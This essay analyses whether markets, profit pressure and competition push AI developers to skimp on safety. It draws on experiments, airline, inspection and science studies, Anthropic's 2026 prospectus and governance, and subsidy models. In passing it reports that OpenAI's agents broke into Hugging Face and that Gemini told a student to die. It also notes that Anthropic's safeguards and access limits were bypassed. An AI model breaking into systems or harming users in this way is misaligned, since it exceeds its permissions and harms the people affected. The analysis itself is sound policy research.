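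Two incidents involving Alphabet, Google's parent company, illustrate the difference. In November 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Alphabet had already warned investors about. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk in its filings before or afterwards.

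The filings don't directly measure cost, because a company may lose money without disclosing the risk, or disclose a risk that never costs it anything. Disclosure also depends on a company's size. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, perhaps because no single incident was large enough to matter to its investors. But the gap between kinds of harm also appears within companies. Alphabet had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 66% of its system failures and none of its harms to social systems, a difference that is hard to explain by its size or its general attitude to disclosure.

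### When the market reward works

A market can reward a precaution if buyers can see the harm it prevents, trace that harm to the product and suffer enough of it to change what they buy. Business customers can often see and trace such harm because they can run their own tests and watch thousands of employees use a product, but even they will learn little about a failure that happens once in ten years.

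As with sexual deepfakes, the victims of AI-made scam ads on Facebook aren't the platform's paying customers, and American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings omitted the relevant type of risk in 42% of fraud incidents, even though fraud is a well-known danger.

A weakness in any one condition reduces the reward for safety. Suppose buyers notice 90% of failures, trace half of those to the right product, bear half of the loss and withdraw business worth as much as they lost. The firm then loses business worth about 23% of the total harm. If buyers bear none of the loss, the firm loses no business, however good they are at noticing and tracing failures.

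Customers may still unintentionally pay for protection against a catastrophe if the same precaution also prevents something they care about. The company at the start of this section bought monitoring because it brought in $30 million of profit from customers worried about their data, and the monitoring also reduced the risk of a $20 billion accident. But if a $20 million version protected the data equally well without reducing that risk, the company would buy it instead, because it would make $10 million a year from the cheaper version and only $5 million from the full one.

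## What experiments and other industries show about profit pressure and safety

Economic models can explain why profit pressure might make a company careless. To find out whether it does, researchers have run a laboratory version of an AI race and studied industries with much longer safety records than AI. Their studies concern three pressures that people often confuse: low profits, earnings targets and competition. A company can face one without the others. For example, a rich monopoly may fall just short of the profit investors expect, while a company with many rivals may be making good profits.

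### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online to play companies racing to develop a technology. Each round, both players chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

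If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts were tiny compared with the prize of 100 points, worth £2, which went to whoever was ahead at the end and was shared if players tied.

The winner could also suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

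The first three rows of this table show a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, the average length under these rules, against a rival who always chose Safe. The last row shows how often people actually chose Unsafe after the first round.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe (a tie) | 59 points | 59 points | 59 points |
| Unsafe once | 109 points | 103 points | 99 points |
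| Always Unsafe | 109 points | 49 points | 12 points |
| Unsafe choices in the experiment | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Choosing Unsafe in a single round was enough to beat a cautious rival, and it carried little risk even in the 90% group. As in the race Armstrong and colleagues modelled, the player who was slightly less safe won the prize.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. People in the 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later, with a different mix of people. About 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once the analysis accounted for players' backgrounds, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically reliable.

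The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people copied their rivals. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But the analysis they had planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, found a much weaker link that was just short of statistical significance.

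The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant in one of the four main versions of the analysis that included race position, and not significant in the other three. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

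The main analysis covers 338 people playing for a few pounds. All of them had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have taken fewer risks without one. Setbacks also hurt only the player who had them, whereas the most worrying AI accidents would mainly hurt outsiders.

### Airlines with low profits

An airline that is short of money may put off maintenance or cut training. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, compared the accident rates of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 with their operating profit margins a year earlier. Using the earlier year matters because an accident can reduce profits. Rose also controlled for other influences on accidents, such as flight length and conditions in Alaska.

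A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with about 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The link was stronger and more certain when Rose compared each airline with itself in better and worse years, which makes it harder to attribute the link to some managers being good at both profits and safety.

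The link seems to come mostly from the smaller airlines in the sample. Rose found no clear effect at the largest ones, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because the Federal Aviation Administration watched them more closely. But accidents were too rare for Rose to be sure that large and small airlines differed.

A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, by Brigham Young University researcher Madsen, complicates the idea that financially weak airlines are more dangerous. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, the airlines were safest when their financial results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident.

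The airlines furthest below their profit goals were not among the least safe, as they should have been if low profits alone made airlines careless. A plausible explanation is that skipping some training can close a small gap but not a large one, so airlines just short of their goals are the most tempted to skip it. The two studies cover different periods and measure different things, so both could be right. An airline could become less safe as its margins shrink over several years, and also in any year when it is just short of its goal.

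### Companies that just meet their earnings targets

Investors can punish a company severely for missing an earnings forecast. In early 2005, eBay's share price fell 22% after its quarterly earnings were one cent below analysts' forecasts. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether companies put workers at risk to avoid missing forecasts. They matched companies' financial results to injury records that individual workplaces keep for the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator.

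Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) reports that injury rates were roughly 12% higher at companies that exactly met or just beat earnings forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending, which can include training and supervision, and where each worker produced more, which suggests a faster pace or longer hours. The spending cuts resemble those in Jeremy Stein's 1989 model, in which managers make hidden cuts to raise the current year's earnings.

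Companies that comfortably beat their forecasts had fewer injuries than those that just met them, though they were presumably busier. A busy year could raise both earnings and injuries even if nobody was trying to meet a target, but that would not easily explain this difference. Still, companies that just meet forecasts may differ from others in ways the data don't capture, and researchers can't randomly assign companies to that group.

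The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. So managers seem less willing to sacrifice safety to meet a target when injuries will soon cost the company money or when someone can object.

Other harm to workers follows a similar pattern. The Foster School of Business's *When Companies Scramble to Meet Earnings Targets, Who Pays the Price?* describes research in which detected labour violations rose when companies were straining to hit earnings targets, and were more common at worksites with more non-white frontline staff.

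Attention from the stock market can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal oversight is weak and few workers belong to unions. Managers at these companies are also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. The lower injury rates may instead reflect analysts' preference for well-run companies. Even if coverage does improve safety, that doesn't have to conflict with Caskey and Ozel's finding, because the analysts who set earnings targets can also ask about injuries. None of this research shows whether going public makes a company less safe overall, because it compares listed companies only with one another.

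Sometimes a safety drive raises profits. MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) describes how Paul O'Neill took over the aluminium company Alcoa and set a goal of zero injuries at all 342 of its facilities. To prevent injuries, managers had to understand and control their production processes much better, which also lowered costs and improved quality. Six years later, earnings per share had risen more than 600%. Alcoa is a single case, remembered because it did so well, and much else affected its profits, but it illustrates how safety work and ordinary quality control can fix the same faults.

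### More competitors

Car inspections are a good test of what competition does when customers prefer a lenient service to an honest one. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state fixes, so they can't compete by charging less. They can still attract drivers by passing cars that should fail.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 of these stations from 2007 to 2010. The average pass rate was 93%. Each additional station within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of less than 0.1 percentage points, or about one extra pass for every hundred cars that should have failed.

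The effect is small, but the pattern looks like cheating. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, were no more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect was also concentrated in cars built before 2001, which the rules made it easier for stations to pass by erasing stored fault codes. New stations, about three-quarters of which closed within two years, responded several times as strongly to nearby competitors as established stations did.

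However, stations choose where to open, and busy areas may differ in other ways. In Chile, the government decides when an area gets another station, so *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) follows the same cars and stations before and after a competitor arrived in 13 local markets. It covers more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old.

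Existing stations passed about 90% of these cars on emissions before a competitor arrived and about 95% afterwards, so they rejected about half as many. The effect was strongest where one firm had previously had a monopoly, and further competitors added little. This would explain the tiny effect in New York, where most stations already had competition. Barahona and colleagues also found almost no effect when they applied the New York method to Santiago, a large city with many stations. Their main estimates depend on only 13 markets and become smaller and less certain without an adjustment for each station's long-term trend.

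Competition made the stations more lenient about brakes and other safety faults as well as emissions. Air pollution rose by about 20%, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. They suggest that drivers learn about a fault even if the car passes, and then repair it later or drive more carefully. Drivers bear much of the harm from a safety fault themselves, so they have much more reason to deal with it than to fix an exhaust that mostly harms other people.

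Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research on carmakers that also links fiercer competition to more cheating. The research used models that combine cars' actual emissions with measures of competition.

Airlines are a counterexample. The United States deregulated them in 1978, which let new companies enter the market, but Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. Passengers care a great deal about crashes, and federal safety inspections continued.

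Competition may also encourage risk-taking indirectly, by reducing profits. A bank's charter value is the value of its licence to operate, which comes mainly from the future profits it allows. A bank with a valuable charter has a lot to lose by failing. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) used data on 85 large American bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 to argue that growing competition had made bank charters less valuable, which led banks to buy riskier assets and keep less capital to absorb losses. Later studies of whether banks take more risks as their charters lose value have had mixed results.

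This is the banking version of the argument that a company worth $1.75 trillion will be careful to protect its future profits. It also shows why the effects of rivals and low profits are hard to separate, since rivals can lower profits. Banks had another reason to gamble, because they paid the same rate for deposit insurance however risky they were.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, compete to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) test whether this competition lowers the quality of their work, using the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of these structures. The data bank records objective measures of the quality of each team's work, such as how finely its experiment resolved the molecule.

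Hill and Stein measured each structure's importance by predicting how many citations it would attract, using only facts that scientists knew before starting. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of importance with structures at the 10th. Scientists working on the more important structures were 60% more likely to be racing another team. They finished more than two months sooner, but the quality of their structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, that is roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

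Important proteins might be harder to study, which could also explain the lower quality of work on them. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map a wide variety of proteins, and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups' work, importance was less strongly linked to poor quality, which suggests that racing caused at least part of the quality gap. In a separate survey, scientists from several fields who imagined facing more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. Unlike the protein comparison, the survey varied competition at random, but it measured only what people said they would do.

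The scientists rushed even though second place was worth having. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish. Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

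### How much of this applies to AI

Of these studies, the one on biologists seems closest to the competition between frontier developers. In both cases, highly skilled teams pursue the same result, being first brings extra rewards, and outsiders can't easily see which checks a team skipped. The comparison works best for flaws that a developer can repair after release, since a later team can redo a poor protein structure. It works less well for a release that causes a catastrophe, because that can't be undone.

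Car inspection is a better guide to harms that fall on outsiders. If AI followed the Chilean pattern, the arrival of a second frontier developer would have mattered far more than that of a sixth, and a merger that left several competitors would do little for safety. But inspection stations charge fixed prices for a nearly identical service, while AI companies can also win customers on price and quality.

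The airline and factory studies come from industries where the government sent inspectors and required companies to report accidents. They measure how much profit pressure affects safety with those protections in place. The effect could be larger in AI, where such protections are newer and weaker.

Accidents were also common enough in those industries for researchers to count. Rose's main data contain nearly 1,000 accidents over 726 airline-years (an airline-year is one airline observed for one year), and the effect of profits was still hard to distinguish from chance. In the invented example, monitoring cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.2%. Over 726 company-years in each group, researchers could expect about 3.6 catastrophes without monitoring and 1.5 with it. There would still be a 23% chance that the monitored group had at least as many catastrophes as the unmonitored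 group. With ten companies in each group, collecting this much data would take 73 years.

Near misses are more common than accidents, so they could provide evidence sooner. In the 1980s, the airlines in Rose's sample reported about 87 hazardous incidents and three accidents per million departures. Among the smaller airlines, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer incident reports, a much clearer result than the one for accidents. But at the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more incident reports and had no clear effect on accidents. Rose warned that careful airlines may report more of their incidents. Similarly, an AI developer that discloses many near misses could be more dangerous than its rivals or more honest.

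## What AI companies' finances and decisions show

Anthropic published the prospectus for its stock market listing on October 26, 2026. Investors can sue a company whose prospectus misleads them, so Anthropic had more reason to be exact in it than in its essays about AI safety. It also had reason to list every danger its lawyers could think of, because a company is harder to sue over a problem it warned investors about. The prospectus is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic plans to make money than of which dangers worry it most.

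### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic describes itself as a public benefit corporation on the cover page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic doesn't promise on that page to put the purpose first.

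About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's S-1 filing describe risks. The filing includes a warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that Anthropic says some people inside the company share (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Anthropic also admits that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already bypassed them (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

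*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, identifies AI that helps to build better AI as the core of the business plan, and reports that Anthropic told investors it will lose to its rivals without this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

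If Anthropic believes its own warning, the lost lead is probably the largest part of what a long pause would cost it.

### How long Anthropic could afford to wait

A short pause is different. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of Anthropic's prospectus, reports revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and the company's first quarterly operating profit, $974 million. About $72 billion of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year is an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did.

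*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) recommends that company boards work out what a 90-day delay would do to the company's finances before they approve a launch. Anthropic's figures allow a rough version of this test. Its operating costs were about $10.6 billion in the second quarter, and it had $131.65 billion in cash, enough to cover about 12 such quarters with no revenue. During a delay, it would still earn revenue from its existing models. A lack of cash therefore can't explain a decision to skip a few weeks of testing.

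Anthropic can easily accept a delay of weeks, but its contracts give it a strong reason to resist one that stops its growth for several years. According to Huxiu, it has committed to spending more than $530 billion on computing over the next eight to ten years. Spread evenly, that is between $53 billion and $66 billion a year, while revenue in the third quarter was running at about $67 billion a year. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases, and Mowshowitz puts total commitments at roughly $800 billion. The estimates presumably differ because they cover different contracts. On the highest one, the yearly bill would exceed Anthropic's current revenue.

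### What public benefit status permits

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, lets the directors of a public benefit corporation give up some profit to benefit outsiders or serve the company's stated purpose. In the invented example, the directors could buy the monitoring, leave shareholders $25 million a year worse off, and defend the choice as a reasonable balance of these interests.

The directors could also refuse. Delaware law protects any balancing decision that is informed and free of conflicts of interest, unless no sensible person would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and in a large listed company they need shares worth at least $2 million. People who might be hurt in an accident can't sue on this ground, because the directors owe them no duty under the public benefit rules. Public benefit status therefore gives some legal cover to directors who are already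 careful, without giving the others a new reason to change.

Anthropic's obligation to balance profit against its purpose might even make it harder to raise money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the obligation could lead some investors to discount the stock. Investors still valued the company at $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, although we can't know what an ordinary corporation with the same business would have been worth.

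### Who can stop a release

Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate votes from profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
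| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

The trust has up to five members, none with a financial interest in Anthropic, and chooses four of the company's seven directors. The founders' single Class F share controls the election of the other three. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that this share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it. Until then, public shareholders can't vote to make Anthropic move faster.

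They can't vote to make it slow down either. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Mark Levine, whose office helps invest New York City's pension funds, urged Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Anthropic went ahead with the listing.

Investors can also influence Anthropic by selling their shares or declining to buy new ones when it needs money. Google and Amazon own shares with almost no votes, but they also have computing agreements with Anthropic worth about $114.5 billion and $110 billion, so Anthropic has good reason to stay on good terms with both. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which should weaken their financial motive to rush, though perhaps not their desire to win.

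The trust's independence depends heavily on its members. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The founders helped select the initial trustees. Current members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the current members look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule them. An earlier critic, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, described both the trust and the board as weak, opaque and open to investor influence.

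Outsiders would struggle to hold Anthropic to the trust's terms. Sharma reports that shareholders can sue to enforce them only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep that much throughout the lawsuit. At Anthropic's current valuation, such a stake would probably cost more than $100 billion. The trustees, the founders' company and Anthropic itself have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

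Under Anthropic's scaling policy, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide whether a model is safe enough to release, rather than these bodies. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create. This exception is well chosen, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument the most tempting.

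OpenAI's overseers have broader formal powers. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns 26% of it. An agreement with California's attorney general lets the foundation appoint and remove every director of the business. It also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

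Critics doubt that the foundation will use these powers against the business, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher behind the term "alignment tax", joined that board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

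At OpenAI, as at Anthropic, the chief executive or someone he designates normally makes the release decision. OpenAI's history also shows that a board's formal power can be ineffective. In November 2023 the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, but a revolt by employees and pressure from investors brought him back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety, so the episode didn't test whether a board could stop a dangerous release. A board that tried would still need the support of employees and investors who stood to lose money from the decision.

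### Safety rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

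A reasonable argument for this clause doesn't depend on profit. Suppose that criminals refused by one model can use a rival's, so the monitoring in the invented example prevents only half as much harm. Its value to society then falls from $60 million to $30 million a year, less than its $40 million cost. But the same rival would also give OpenAI a commercial reason to cut safeguards. Outsiders couldn't tell from the cut alone which reason was behind it, and the company's own staff might find it hard to tell.

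That same month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to more efficient and automated testing. This is plausible, and a small update to a familiar model may also need less work than a new one, but competition would also have shortened testing. It would be easier to tell whether companies were testing faster or just testing less if they published how many planned tests they had finished before each release and how many serious faults users found afterwards.

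In February 2026, Anthropic changed its policy on when it must pause. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the old policy contained a hard stop, while the new one requires a pause only if Anthropic leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is material. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change to *TIME* by arguing that a pause by Anthropic alone wouldn't make the world safer. Memorandum calls this argument coherent but points out that every participant in an arms race has used the same logic.

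If two companies adopted the rule of pausing only when in the lead, and each believed the other was slightly ahead, neither would pause, however dangerous both thought the technology was. This could easily happen if the companies disagreed about which tests matter.

Anthropic also had financial reasons to want more freedom. It raised $30 billion from investors in the month it dropped the commitment. The timing proves little, since fast-growing companies are often raising money, and a company with no investors could have reasoned as Kaplan did. Anthropic returned to the same position in June. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* describes a company report on AI that builds AI, in which Anthropic favoured keeping the option to slow down but said it would pause only if its competitors verifiably paused too. Three days before that report, Anthropic (2026) had announced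 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus.

### Caution that cost money, and what else might explain it

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most visible case of a safety position hurting its business. After Anthropic refused in February to allow certain military uses of Claude, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases. The refusal is hard to explain as profit-seeking, even though the publicity brought Claude many ordinary users. But the dispute was about what customers may do with a model, so it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would delay releasing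 one.

Anthropic has also withheld Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, from the public, and offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Glasswing. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) describes how Anthropic extended the programme in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to 12 months, perhaps without similar safeguards, so early access would give defenders time to repair their systems.

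Limited access also suits a company that is short of computing power, or one that wants to tell customers that its product is too powerful for general sale. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group got past the restriction through a contractor's account on the day Anthropic announced Mythos.

Government pressure can lead to restrictions that a company doesn't think are necessary. In June, US officials flagged some of Anthropic's models as dangerous. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities behind the warning minor and said rival models could produce the same results without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the disputed ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. A restriction that followed such a warning would be better evidence of the government's estimate of the danger than of Anthropic's.

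OpenAI's caution over Astra in August is easier to explain. The company had defined "critical" hacking ability before its staff concluded that they couldn't rule it out, so the most natural explanation is that its estimate of the risk changed. But OpenAI's agents had recently broken into Hugging Face, so the company also needed to reassure customers and officials. It may also have needed the time to install the monitors, whether or not it wanted a pause. The open-ended training pause that OpenAI announced in September is harder to judge.

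The delay to OpenAI's stock market listing is much weaker evidence of caution. In June, Axios thought OpenAI would probably publish its prospectus before Anthropic set its share price. By late October, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that the listing was expected the following year, but gave no reason for the delay. OpenAI might have wanted to fix its safety problems first, but it might equally have been waiting for better market conditions or avoiding competition with Anthropic's very large share sale. Delaying a share sale also doesn't slow the release of any model. It spares managers quarterly scrutiny for a while, but they must raise the money elsewhere.

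In November, Anthropic decided to delay training its newest model by at least six weeks. This is the most surprising of these cases, because a month earlier the company had apparently told investors that it wouldn't slow down alone. No specific incident prompted the delay, so Anthropic may have become more worried about the technology in general, or may have wanted to show rivals that a pause was possible.

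There are less flattering explanations for the delay. Mowshowitz reports that customers disliked several of Anthropic's recent Opus models and that the company struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. If Anthropic was unhappy with its methods, it might have wanted a few extra weeks before an expensive training run anyway. The share price rose on the news, so the delay may have cost shareholders nothing, but Anthropic couldn't have been sure of that beforehand.

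### Disclosures that would separate the explanations

Companies already hold records that would help to settle most of these questions.

| Possible reason for a delay | Record that would support it |
|---|---|
| A higher estimate of the risk | Test results dated before the decision, and the limit they crossed |
| Technical trouble | Failed training runs, or performance targets the model missed |
| Government pressure | Dated requests or warnings from officials |
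| A shortage of computing power | Chip use before the delay, and a release that followed new deliveries |
| Publicity | Little lost revenue or computing time, and no change in the safety work planned |

Several reasons could be true at once. The records would be most useful if companies had to write down the planned release date and the conditions for a delay before testing began, since a company can always find a good reason afterwards. Similarly, Sharma proposes that anyone who overrides a safeguard should have to record their name and reasons before the release.

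A prospectus covers the losses that investors might bear rather than the harm to everyone, so *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argues for a second prospectus about risks to the public. This second prospectus would be more informative if it included spending as well as warnings, because warnings are easy to publish and Anthropic has already published 94 pages of them.

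A company's total safety spending could be misleading. By Huxiu's figures, Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost about $7.3 billion in all of 2025 and $7.8 billion in the first half of 2026, so the yearly rate roughly doubled. A safety budget that grew by half over that time would still have fallen by about 30% as a share of computing costs. A company could also count work that customers already pay for as safety spending, such as reducing how often its models make up facts. Separate figures for protecting customers and for preventing catastrophes would show how much the company spends on safety work that customers don't already pay for.

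Some of this information could help attackers, or tempt rivals to hurry by showing them how close they are. Companies could give those details to an independent auditor and publish only the totals, or publish everything a year later.

The cost of a training pause may depend mostly on how the company used its chips in the meantime. At the rate of the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $300 million a week on computing, or $1.8 billion in six weeks. If a third of that would have gone to the delayed training and those chips sat idle, the pause wasted about $600 million. If Anthropic instead used them to serve paying customers or run other experiments, it may have lost very little except time.

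## Subsidies, tax credits and public purchasing for safety work

A government that wants more safety work can pay part of the cost. Suppose monitoring costs a company $40 million a year and is worth $60 million to society, but only $15 million of that goes to the company. With a 25% tax credit, monitoring would still cost the company $30 million, more than it gains, so it wouldn't do it. The credit would have to reach 62.5% to bring the company's cost down to the $15 million it gains.

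Even the larger credit is good value for the public. Taxpayers would pay $25 million a year, and people outside the company would avoid an expected $45 million of harm.

A company needs a much larger subsidy when it has rivals. Suppose again that monitoring slows the company's releases and sends customers worth $30 million of profit a year to a competitor. Even if the government paid the whole monitoring bill, the company would still refuse to monitor, because it would lose $30 million to gain $15 million.

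| | Company gives up | Company gains | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring doesn't affect sales | $40 million | $15 million | $25 million (62.5% of the bill) |
| Monitoring loses customers to a rival | $70 million | $15 million | $55 million (137.5% of the bill) |
| Monitoring attracts customers | $40 million | $45 million | None |

If the government subsidises the rival too and both companies monitor, neither loses customers. But either could still take $30 million from the other by stopping, so the government would have to keep paying each of them $55 million.

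A company that gains customers by monitoring would do it anyway, so a 25% credit would give it $10 million without producing any extra safety work (the credit would have no "additionality"). If monitoring doesn't affect sales, the credit changes the decision only for companies with between $10 billion and $13.3 billion to lose in an accident. Companies with less to lose still wouldn't monitor, and those with more would receive the credit for monitoring they would have done anyway.

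### Cheaper computing power

A government could instead subsidise the computing power that safety work needs, but developers can use the same chips to make their models more capable. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race for a prize in which developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' combined performance. If there is a disaster, nobody collects the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

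Performance, p, and safety, s, depend on computing power as follows:

p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α ÷ p^θ

Safety, s, is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, so an s of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety, respectively, improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

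If computing power gets cheaper and a developer doubles the amount it uses for each purpose, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ), so safety improves only if α is greater than θβ. With α and β both at 0.5, a developer that started with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster would end up with about an 83% chance if θ is 0.5, but only 77% if θ is 1.5.

Real developers could also change how they divide their computing power. Jensen and colleagues allow for this and find that the same condition holds when the developers are identical: more expensive computing makes a safe outcome more likely if, and only if,

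θ > α ÷ β.

This result is a pattern found by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of values, not a proof. The real value of θ is also uncertain. The paper cites a study in which language models' helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as the models grew, but a chatbot that avoids harmful answers may still be hard to control as an agent. If safety gets much harder as models improve, cheap computing for every developer would make a disaster more likely.

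### Favouring one developer

In the model, a very large subsidy for a single developer almost guarantees a safe outcome. The developer's rivals fall so far behind that it no longer needs to hurry and can spend its cheap computing power on safety. A small subsidy can make the outcome less safe, because a slight lead may tempt the rivals to cut corners to catch up.

The result assumes that the favoured developer has something to lose from a disaster, and that better performance helps it only by improving its odds of winning. If the developer could earn more by building a more capable model, it would still have a reason to rush even with no serious competitor.

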